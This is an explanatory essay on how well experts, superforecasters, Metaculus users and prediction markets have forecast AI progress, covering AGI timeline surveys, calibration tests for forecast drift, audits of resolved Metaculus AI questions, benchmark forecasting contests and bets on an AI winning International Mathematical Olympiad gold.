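In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters in LEAP, the repeated survey, gave dates for AGI. The median expert date was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both are much later than the Metaculus date for general AI, but LEAP's definition is stricter. It requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. AGI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

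The LEAP experts' date is 2050, three years later than the 2047 from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although LEAP's criteria are less demanding in some respects. HLMI covers physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. The two surveys had different samples and asked about different events. AI Impacts asked when HLMI would be feasible, while LEAP asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, and they could take years to agree.

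LEAP's dates are also conditional on that agreement coming before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance. Counting the other 20% makes the dates later. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For the overall probability to be 50%, the conditional probability must be 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which the forecast reaches in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

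Superforecasters gave the earlier date here, although on LEAP's questions experts have usually expected more progress. The three-year difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the experts' middle range runs from 2039 to 2065.

### Testing for drift

None of these dates for human-level AI can yet be scored as right or wrong, but the revisions can be checked for drift. Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something new. However, they should not be able to tell in advance which way they will change, because they could then improve the forecast by changing it immediately. In symbols, if D is the arrival date and E_t[D] is the date expected on average given the information at time t, then

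E_t[D] = E_t[E_{t+1}[D]]

A forecaster's expected date today equals the average of the dates they might expect next year, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thinks there is a 50% chance that progress will be fast and human-level AI will arrive in 2040, and a 50% chance that progress will be slow and it will arrive in 2080. The expected arrival date is 2060. During the next year, the forecaster will see how well a new kind of AI system works. The chance of impressive results is 80% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow.

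Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives fast AI progress a 50% chance and expects human-level AI in 2060. Within a year, the forecaster will see new results, which are equally likely to be impressive or disappointing. Impressive results would raise the probability of fast progress to 80% and move the expected date to 2048. Disappointing results would lower the probability to 20% and move the date to 2072. The average of the two dates is still 2060, but the forecaster is certain to revise the date by 12 years. A drop of 13 years, like the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, therefore doesn't prove bad forecasting.

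The example also gives a check for overreaction. The forecaster's standard deviation falls from 20 years to 16, so the variance, its square, falls from 400 to 256. The difference, 144, is the square of the 12-year revision. A calibrated forecaster's squared revisions should on average equal the fall in variance, so someone who makes large revisions year after year without becoming more certain is probably overreacting. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI shrank from 31 years to 20, which is at least consistent with the group having learned something.

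Counting how often a forecast moves earlier or later can be misleading. Suppose human-level AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, so the expected wait is always 20 years. There is a 95% chance that a year passes without AI and the expected date moves one year later, and a 5% chance that AI arrives 19 years ahead of the expected date. The revisions average zero, but nearly all of them are towards later dates. As long as human-level AI has not arrived, calibrated forecasts should therefore tend to slip slightly later, and a long run of revisions towards earlier dates is more surprising than if both directions were equally likely. Revisions to a calibrated forecast average exactly zero for mean dates and for the probability of an event by a fixed date, but only approximately zero for medians, which surveys and Metaculus report.

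Forecast dates have moved later as well as earlier. The HLMI median barely moved for six years before it fell. The date for full automation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a separate 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their median moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. LessWrong's census medians also moved later for several years before they fell to 2040.

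Most of the large moves toward earlier dates came between 2020 and 2023, when language models improved quickly and everyone saw the same results. The moves on Metaculus, in the researcher surveys and on LessWrong are therefore closer to one surprise than to three, and a calibrated group can be surprised once. Bias would be much easier to establish if the dates had kept moving earlier through several unrelated developments.

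Forecasts can also seem to drift because different people answered each survey. LEAP avoids this by surveying the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. Their forecasts shifted modestly towards greater impact, with the experts' average rising by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Among LEAP participants overall, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

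If the 2026 dates are about right, most forecasters in 2016 and early 2020 gave dates that were decades too late. The revisions alone don't show that those forecasters misjudged the evidence they had, nor are the revisions a reason to expect the dates to keep getting earlier. Between early 2020 and about 2023, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved roughly eight years earlier each year. Extending that trend for another year would have put the date in the past, but by 2026 the median had moved later, to 2028, before falling back to 2027.

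## Metaculus on its resolved AI questions

Metaculus had resolved about 150 narrower AI questions by 2023, though its two long-running questions about general AI are still open. Between 2021 and 2023, four audits compared forecasts on these narrower questions with what happened. The audits share some questions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent audits would be.

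### Dillon's audit of 2021

In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, when the answer was usually not yet obvious. Of these, 41 asked whether something would happen by a deadline, 16 asked for a number and 7 for a date.

The yes-or-no questions gave the clearest sign of bias. The community gave the 41 events an average chance of 43%, which implies that 17 or 18 would happen, but only 11 did. The directional bias was about +0.16, towards expecting too much progress. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of so few events happening. Dillon pointed out that AI questions are probably correlated, which makes the result less surprising. Some events also failed to happen for reasons that had little to do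 with AI's abilities. For example, nobody seemed to have tried to improve the record on some tasks.

This bias did not show up in the community's Brier score of 0.203, which was almost exactly what a calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would expect. Answering 30% to every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.197 (lower is better).

On the numeric questions, eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress, so there was no bias. But the forecasters were far too sure of their numbers. Only two of the 16 results, both counts of published papers, fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly about 0.2% of the time.

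Six of the seven resolved date questions resolved earlier than forecast, mostly because questions with later dates were still open. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) reports the same timing problem for 35 of 2,018 Metaculus events in an August 2024 sample. To avoid this problem, Dillon checked all 41 date questions, open or resolved. The community had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the check. Its probabilities implied that at least 5.75 of those 11 would resolve, and four did.

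Dillon found weak evidence that the community expected progress too soon. His sample was also incomplete. A person who had written many of the open questions told him that up to 40 were overdue and would soon be resolved, but 18 months later this had not happened.

### The dispute over "near chance"

A March 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that, on Metaculus' public track record page, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 across all yes-or-no questions but a much worse 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". The post described the AI score as close to that of random predictions, since always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

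Metaculus (2023) replied in May with its own analysis. It combined four AI categories, for a total of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 continuous ones, where the answer is a number or a date. It also scored the "Metaculus prediction", an aggregate that gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result away from the middle to correct for the caution of crowds.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 continuous questions |
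|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted aggregate | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

For the continuous questions, the uninformed forecast spreads its probability evenly over each question's allowed range. Metaculus rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS roughly comparable to a Brier score.

Differences in the sample explain much of the disagreement. The March post used one category with about 50 resolved questions, and warned that other categories also contained AI questions. Including all four categories improved the community's score from 0.237 to 0.207. The March post also noted that the weighted aggregate did much better than the community in that one category, scoring 0.168.

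The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a good score. Metaculus argued that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score worse than 0.207 on average on any question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. The simulation described earlier showed that a calibrated crowd could easily have scored worse. Metaculus reasoned that if the data cannot rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the forecasts are near chance.

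That conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which events will happen. A better test is whether the community beats a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolve yes. In the March post's category, 36.5% of the questions resolved yes, so the constant forecast would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. If the share was the same among Metaculus's 64 questions, the community's 0.207 was a modest improvement. If it was 30%, the constant forecast would have scored 0.210, and the community was barely better. The test is demanding because nobody knows the share in advance, but the weighted aggregate beats the constant forecast in either case.

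The evidence of Metaculus's skill was stronger on the continuous questions. The community's error was 44% below that of the uninformed forecast, and resampling the questions gave less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained the difference. However, the uninformed forecast spread probability evenly across the range, which is easy to beat. Anyone who knows a benchmark's current record also knows that next year's is more likely to be near it than at the far end of the range.

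In the comments, Peter Mühlbacher, a staff member who co-wrote the reply, said the community had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions with the worst scores. Pushing forecasts further from the middle made the overconfidence worse, so the weighted aggregate lost its advantage on those questions. Dillon had found the same overconfidence two years earlier. Another commenter asked for the data and code because Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself. Mühlbacher pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger project.

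### Why AI questions scored worse than the site average

Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most, and difficulty alone could produce a gap of this size. An equally skilled, calibrated forecaster would score about 0.126 if every event had a 15% chance and about 0.207 if every event had a 29% chance.

But difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. The table shows average Brier scores from the track record page in March 2023 for forecasts made at different times before the questions resolved.

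| Time before resolution | All questions, community | AI category, community | AI category, weighted aggregate | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 |

The weighted aggregate uses the same users' forecasts as the community prediction. The two scored almost the same across the whole site, 0.120 against 0.126, but the aggregate did much better on AI questions. Some users evidently knew more about AI than the median forecast reflected, though the samples at six months and a year are too small to show how much more. The rows also cover different sets of questions, so the aggregate's apparent improvement at longer range may be an accident.

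One possible reason is that AI attracts many casual forecasters. Among 33 AI questions in the March post, those with more forecasts had somewhat worse scores, though the correlation was only 0.32 and not quite statistically significant. Scores were also worse on questions where the community prediction had moved more than its gain in certainty justified, the check for overreaction described earlier for AGI dates. Users may have overreacted to news, or the questions with the most surprising news may have been the hardest. On average, the excess movement was small enough to be due to chance.

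The AI questions on Metaculus cover laboratory funding, export bans, laws and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI systems can do. Metaculus cautioned that a good record across these topics would not guarantee accuracy on any particular question, such as when AGI will arrive.

### The Open Philanthropy tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the weighted aggregate forecast as it stood when each question closed to new forecasts. For each question, he calculated where the true value fell in the forecast distribution, with higher positions always meaning faster progress. If the forecasts were unbiased,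 about a quarter of the true values should fall in each quarter of the distribution.

Taken together, the results showed no bias. Splitting them by subject gave a different picture, as these counts from Prieto's data show.

| Subject | Questions | Slowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fastest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Publication counts | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
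| Computing power | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology share prices, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The misses on benchmark questions were often small. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. The forecast was bad because the middle half of its distribution ran only from 57.3 to 57.6. Forecasters had expected almost no change in the four months after the question closed, but a new paper then beat the record by an amount Prieto considered unsurprising given the longer trend. Several other benchmark questions followed the same pattern.

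A benchmark record can only stay the same or improve, so overconfidence that it won't change always leads forecasters to underestimate progress. Some of the bias on benchmarks may be the overconfidence that Mühlbacher described, which the weighted aggregate amplifies. Forecasters overestimated progress when researchers lost interest in a benchmark. For February 2023, the median forecast for the best score on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* was about 1.5 million, but the qualifying record was still 43,791.

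Forecasters expected the number of AI papers to keep growing exponentially, and predicted about 44,700 papers on computer vision over two years, but the actual number was 37,100. Their worst errors on computing power were on two questions about how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. Chip shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up, and for January 2022 they forecast three times the actual value. Their median forecast for the largest AI training run by early 2023 was 1.8 times the true figure.

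Prieto noted that the results fit the view that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag. He also gave reasons to doubt that view. The supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

The table also contains fewer independent results than it appears to. The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 measures, most of them repeated for two or three dates, and two of the measures are indices of image benchmarks. Prieto found that the difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was significant at the 1% level, but he treated the questions as independent. The difference is probably real for these benchmarks in these two years, but it is weak evidence of a general tendency.

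### How accurate the tournament forecasts were

Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better and zero means the forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible values. Each additional point means the forecast gave twice as much probability to values near the true one. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, which means they gave those values about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would. The average for all continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or 4.5 times as much. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance.

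A few questions dominate that average. Without the two about graphics chips it would be 0.93, and without the four best-scoring questions it would be 0.37. Two of those four were about *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the result was at the very bottom of the allowed range, which Prieto thinks made the scores partly artificial.

In the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Mühlbacher objected to the comparison with the rest of the site, arguing that most Metaculus questions stay open until shortly before the answer is known, so their closing forecasts benefit from late news. All 69 tournament questions closed at least 120 days before the result, and 32 closed more than a year before. He suggested averaging each score over the question's whole life, as Metaculus does. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat if most of the site's questions did close near their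 resolution. The tournament forecasters had to predict much further ahead, so the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 is weak evidence on whether they were worse at AI than at other subjects.

Mühlbacher also disliked the statistic that about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread, because it could sound like a poor result. Even a perfect forecaster cannot beat an even spread every time. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice gives more probability than an even spread to the sums from 5 to 9, and less to the others. That forecast beats the even spread only when the sum is from 5 to 9, which happens two times in three. Prieto replied that anyone with a better baseline than an even spread should use it, but he had not thought one existed for these questions.

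Prieto found no sign that forecasts made further ahead were less accurate, but his data could not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval included a fall in the score of up to 0.002 per day, or 0.7 over a year, which is as large as the average score. Having more forecasters made no measurable difference either, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but he thought forecasters had probably started to correct for this bias, as he had. Metaculus then opened a question on how biased its community would be on the remaining benchmark questions, and warned that forecasters might overreact to Prieto's findings.

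### The earlier tournament with experts

In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a smaller set of AI questions on a separate part of its site for some of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto found that 34 had resolved, 23 of them yes-or-no and 11 continuous. The group's average score on the continuous questions was 1.766, which means it put about 3.4 times as much probability near the true value as an even spread would have. That was well above the later tournament's average of 0.701. He found no directional bias, and very weak evidence that the yes-or-no forecasts were too cautious.

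The selected forecasters and the open crowd answered different questions at different times, so the selected forecasters' better average score does not establish that they were better at forecasting. Eleven questions are also very few for a score that varies so much. If scores varied as much as they did in the later tournament, the difference between the averages is only about 1.5 standard errors, short of the conventional threshold of two. Top forecasters and AI safety experts answered together, so the result cannot show which of them did better.

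### No audit since June 2023

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the Metaculus AI questions that resolved from 2024 to 2026. The latest results in the tournament analysis date from February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, so they predate the fastest progress.

More recent work on Metaculus data does not fill the gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a community Brier score of 0.084 on 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025, but it sorts them into broad topics such as technology and economics, with no separate category for AI. The analyses Metaculus published in spring 2026 mostly examine how well AI systems forecast.

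Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest newsletter were close to the result on most of the benchmarks in the survey. This is the best clue about whether forecasters still underestimate benchmark results, though it comes from a different group than Metaculus forecasters.

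## Mathematics tests and the Olympiad gold medal

Different groups of forecasters have predicted the same AI milestones most often in mathematics, so their forecasts are easiest to compare there. Between 2021 and 2025, experts, superforecasters, Metaculus users and market traders forecast AI's scores on the same tests or the date of its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students.

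### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released. Forecasters gave probability distributions and competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each benchmark. Steinhardt compared the forecasts for 2022 with the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

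| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognise pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The best MATH score at the start of the contest was 6.9%. Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but AI reached that level three years early.

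The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. Google released Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, and it raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had released the result a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But a good forecast distribution should have allowed for such a jump, and the MMLU forecast was 11 points too low without any similar coincidence.

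Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which explains part of the overconfidence, but other forecasts suggest that it was a small part. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, had published his own MATH forecast, and the result was even further out in the tail of his forecast than in Hypermind's. Lifland replied that the software had restricted him too, but he was 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI. Their software had no such limit, and they gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by then.

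One commenter suggested that forecasters should have looked at how fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. The commenter admitted to thinking of this only in hindsight.

### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and he later compared them with those of Metaculus and Hypermind in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). By June 2023, the MATH record had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus community's forecasts were similar, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

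Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods would probably give 74.2%. One reader wondered whether the Hypermind aggregate still included forecasts from the year before. Another reader, who had taken part, thought that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI and that a chart of current scores had led them to guess too low. This participant had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months, so formal forecasts can miss the best-informed people.

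The second round shows that the crowd on one platform can do much better than the crowd on another, but it covers only two questions. Steinhardt also graded his own forecasts, though he had written down his reasons in advance, and most of the improvements he had listed did happen. His main omission was that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

After the first round, Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind. He based this on informal remarks, such as one person's view that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond AI's abilities. A year later he thought better of experts, because the AI experts in the XPT seemed to be doing better than the superforecasters. He suggested that experts are more accurate when they write down numbers and can win money than when they talk informally, and that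 those who volunteer forecasts may be better than average.

### How the XPT worked

In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts were given the same questions. Rose Hadshar's overview for the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, swaps these two numbers, but its own results table shows 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI, more than the 80 it reports. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate change.

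The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another debate. Finally, participants read other teams' arguments and could change their forecasts one last time. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

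Participants could win money for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030 and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 for decades, so for later dates the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

The experts were an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9%. Those who finished may therefore have taken rapid AI progress more seriously than most AI researchers did.

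*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate did little to change either side's views, despite the prizes for persuasion. The superforecasters did, however, raise their forecasts for MATH substantially. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, only just above the score that Minerva reached while they were forecasting. Many had apparently not heard of Minerva or had run out of time to take it into account. Their final forecasts still turned out too low, even though at least one participant cited the first Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress.

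### What the panel expected on four AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results, including one on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
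| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These probabilities are derived from the participants' forecasts. For questions about a quantity, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and a curve through those five points gives a probability for any range of scores. Any exact score has almost no probability, so a figure such as 21.4% is best understood as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. For example, the AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, they gave a 21.4% chance to scores of about 87% or more. For the Olympiad, participants gave a distribution over years, and the figure is the total probability for 2025 or earlier.

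The table includes the Olympiad question only because it resolved early, and that selection makes the forecasts look too pessimistic. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they are fairer evidence. On those three, the experts' average forecast was 30% and the superforecasters' was 12%.

A calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure, because results should be above the forecaster's median as often as below it. If the three results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a 12% chance of averaging as low as the experts did, but only a 0.8% chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters did.

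But the results were not independent, because a large improvement in language models tends to raise all three scores. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that stood in June 2023, and the MATH record at that time came from a version of GPT-4 with further training on step-by-step solutions. The Olympiad medal also came from language models. If the three benchmark results always rose and fell together, the chances of doing this badly would be 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. The true chances are somewhere between these figures and those that assume independence, so bad luck could easily explain the experts' misses but is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters'.

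The experts' lead on all four results could likewise come from one correct belief, that language models would keep improving quickly.

In August 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, already above the experts' median forecast for 2024. Readers of Steinhardt's second post disagreed about whether such scores counted under Metaculus's resolution criteria. The original rules excluded calculators because a short program can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer.

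### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Across all resolved questions, the experts' advantage disappears. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

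Climate technology helps to explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts on climate and on AI were mostly different people, but both expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The results therefore give little support to the idea that either group is generally better at forecasting technology.

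Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. They would be less reliable for AI benchmarks. A no-change forecast made in mid-2022 would have put the MATH record at about 50% in 2024, well below even the experts' median forecast of 80%.

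Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median was more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend. In 2022, combining many people's forecasts would have improved accuracy more than picking the right group to trust.

The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risks deserved more trust. The two groups disagreed widely about those risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. But the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero.

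This weakens an argument from the tournament's first results. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers had given lower estimates of risk, and Hadshar's overview suggested that their estimates might deserve more weight. There was already reason for caution, because the superforecasters' advantage in predicting others' answers came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

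More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Two well-known figures in AI safety made forecasts about the Olympiad several months before the XPT began. In a discussion in November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded the institute now called MIRI, gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, a researcher who took part in the 2008 Olympiad, gave 8%. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. An AI built before the contest had to win gold under the normal time limits at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

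At each Olympiad, contestants work on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano thought that a specialised theorem-proving program might get gold in a year when the problems suited it. Some types of problem, including much of geometry, can be easier for machines than for people. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard problems that needed a new trick, and gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests.

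Christiano proposed that if AI won gold, Yudkowsky should gain one "bit" of credibility. A bit corresponds to a factor of two, and Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If AI failed, Christiano would gain much less, because 92% and 84% are close together:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13

Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so other people could reasonably change their opinions by less.

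Commenters disagreed about which number was unusual. One thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and another gave 30%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him, and the XPT experts' 8.6% later that year was almost identical to his 8%. In a separate LessWrong post, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, an enthusiast bet on success.

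In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved four of the six Olympiad problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. That was enough for a silver medal, although AlphaProof took far longer than the contest allows. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result from an experimental language model. According to the conditions quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google soon announced its own gold-level result, graded by Olympiad officials.

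Both models solved the same five problems and failed on the hardest. Christiano was too pessimistic about AI winning gold but right to doubt that it would solve the hardest problem. He had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would change his views less. He also wrongly thought a specialised theorem prover was the most likely kind of system to win gold.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he had reached his 8% estimate. In 2021, he at first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate within days, after looking at old problems and the scores needed for a medal, although nothing had changed in AI. He thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine, and that wanting to seem consistent had kept his final estimate too low.

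### Metaculus and Manifold before July 2025

Metaculus opened its main question on the Olympiad in March 2021. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is stricter than the other forecasts because the winning system must be open-source. When Minerva raised the MATH record to 50.3% in mid-2022, a reader of Steinhardt's first post was surprised that the predicted date on this question had hardly changed. The table shows the later community predictions.

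| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2024 | July 2026 | March 2025 to October 2028 |
| About March 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2028 |
| Just before the 2025 Olympiad | 21 June 2026 | – |
| After the 2025 results | 15 August 2026 | – |

The OpenAI and Google models were not open-source, so their results did not settle the question. The Olympiad takes place every July, so a median forecast of summer 2026 amounts to a guess that an open-source system would win gold at the 2026 contest. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, DeepSeekMath-V2, that reached gold level on the 2025 problems, but these had been public for four months. The forecasts for open-source AI therefore seem to have been roughly right, and it would be unfair to judge them as a year late in predicting the first gold by any AI.

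On a related Metaculus question about when a publicly available language model would win gold, the median forecast just before the 2025 Olympiad was 10 January 2026. The models that won in July were experimental and not publicly available, so this date was not clearly too late either.

Manifold's market on the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that AI had succeeded. It opened in early 2022, and one trader soon pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. A price that one person can move by 18 points is weak evidence of what traders in general believe. The same trader complained that the money would probably be stuck until 2025. Having money tied up for that long gives people a reason to stay out of a market even when they think the price is wrong.

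By 2025 the market had about 2,900 traders. Its price was 69% around May, 58% around June and 45% shortly before the Olympiad. A second market, on gold at the 2025 contest itself, fell from 52% to 45% between about May and June. Part of the gap came from the wording. "By the end of 2025" could be read to include a later attempt at the same problems, and Christiano said he would have given that version 10% instead of 8%. When OpenAI announced its result, the main market rose to 93%. It resolved yes after Christiano confirmed that AI had succeeded.

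A price of 45% was a reasonable forecast shortly before the contest. AlphaProof had solved four problems the year before, but the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of the six on the 2025 US olympiad, a similar contest. Still, the price had been higher two months earlier, so the forecast became less accurate as the contest approached.

### Who came closest to predicting gold

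The table shows scores for the forecasts of gold by 2025, where lower is better. It leaves out Metaculus because the questions there were about other kinds of system.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
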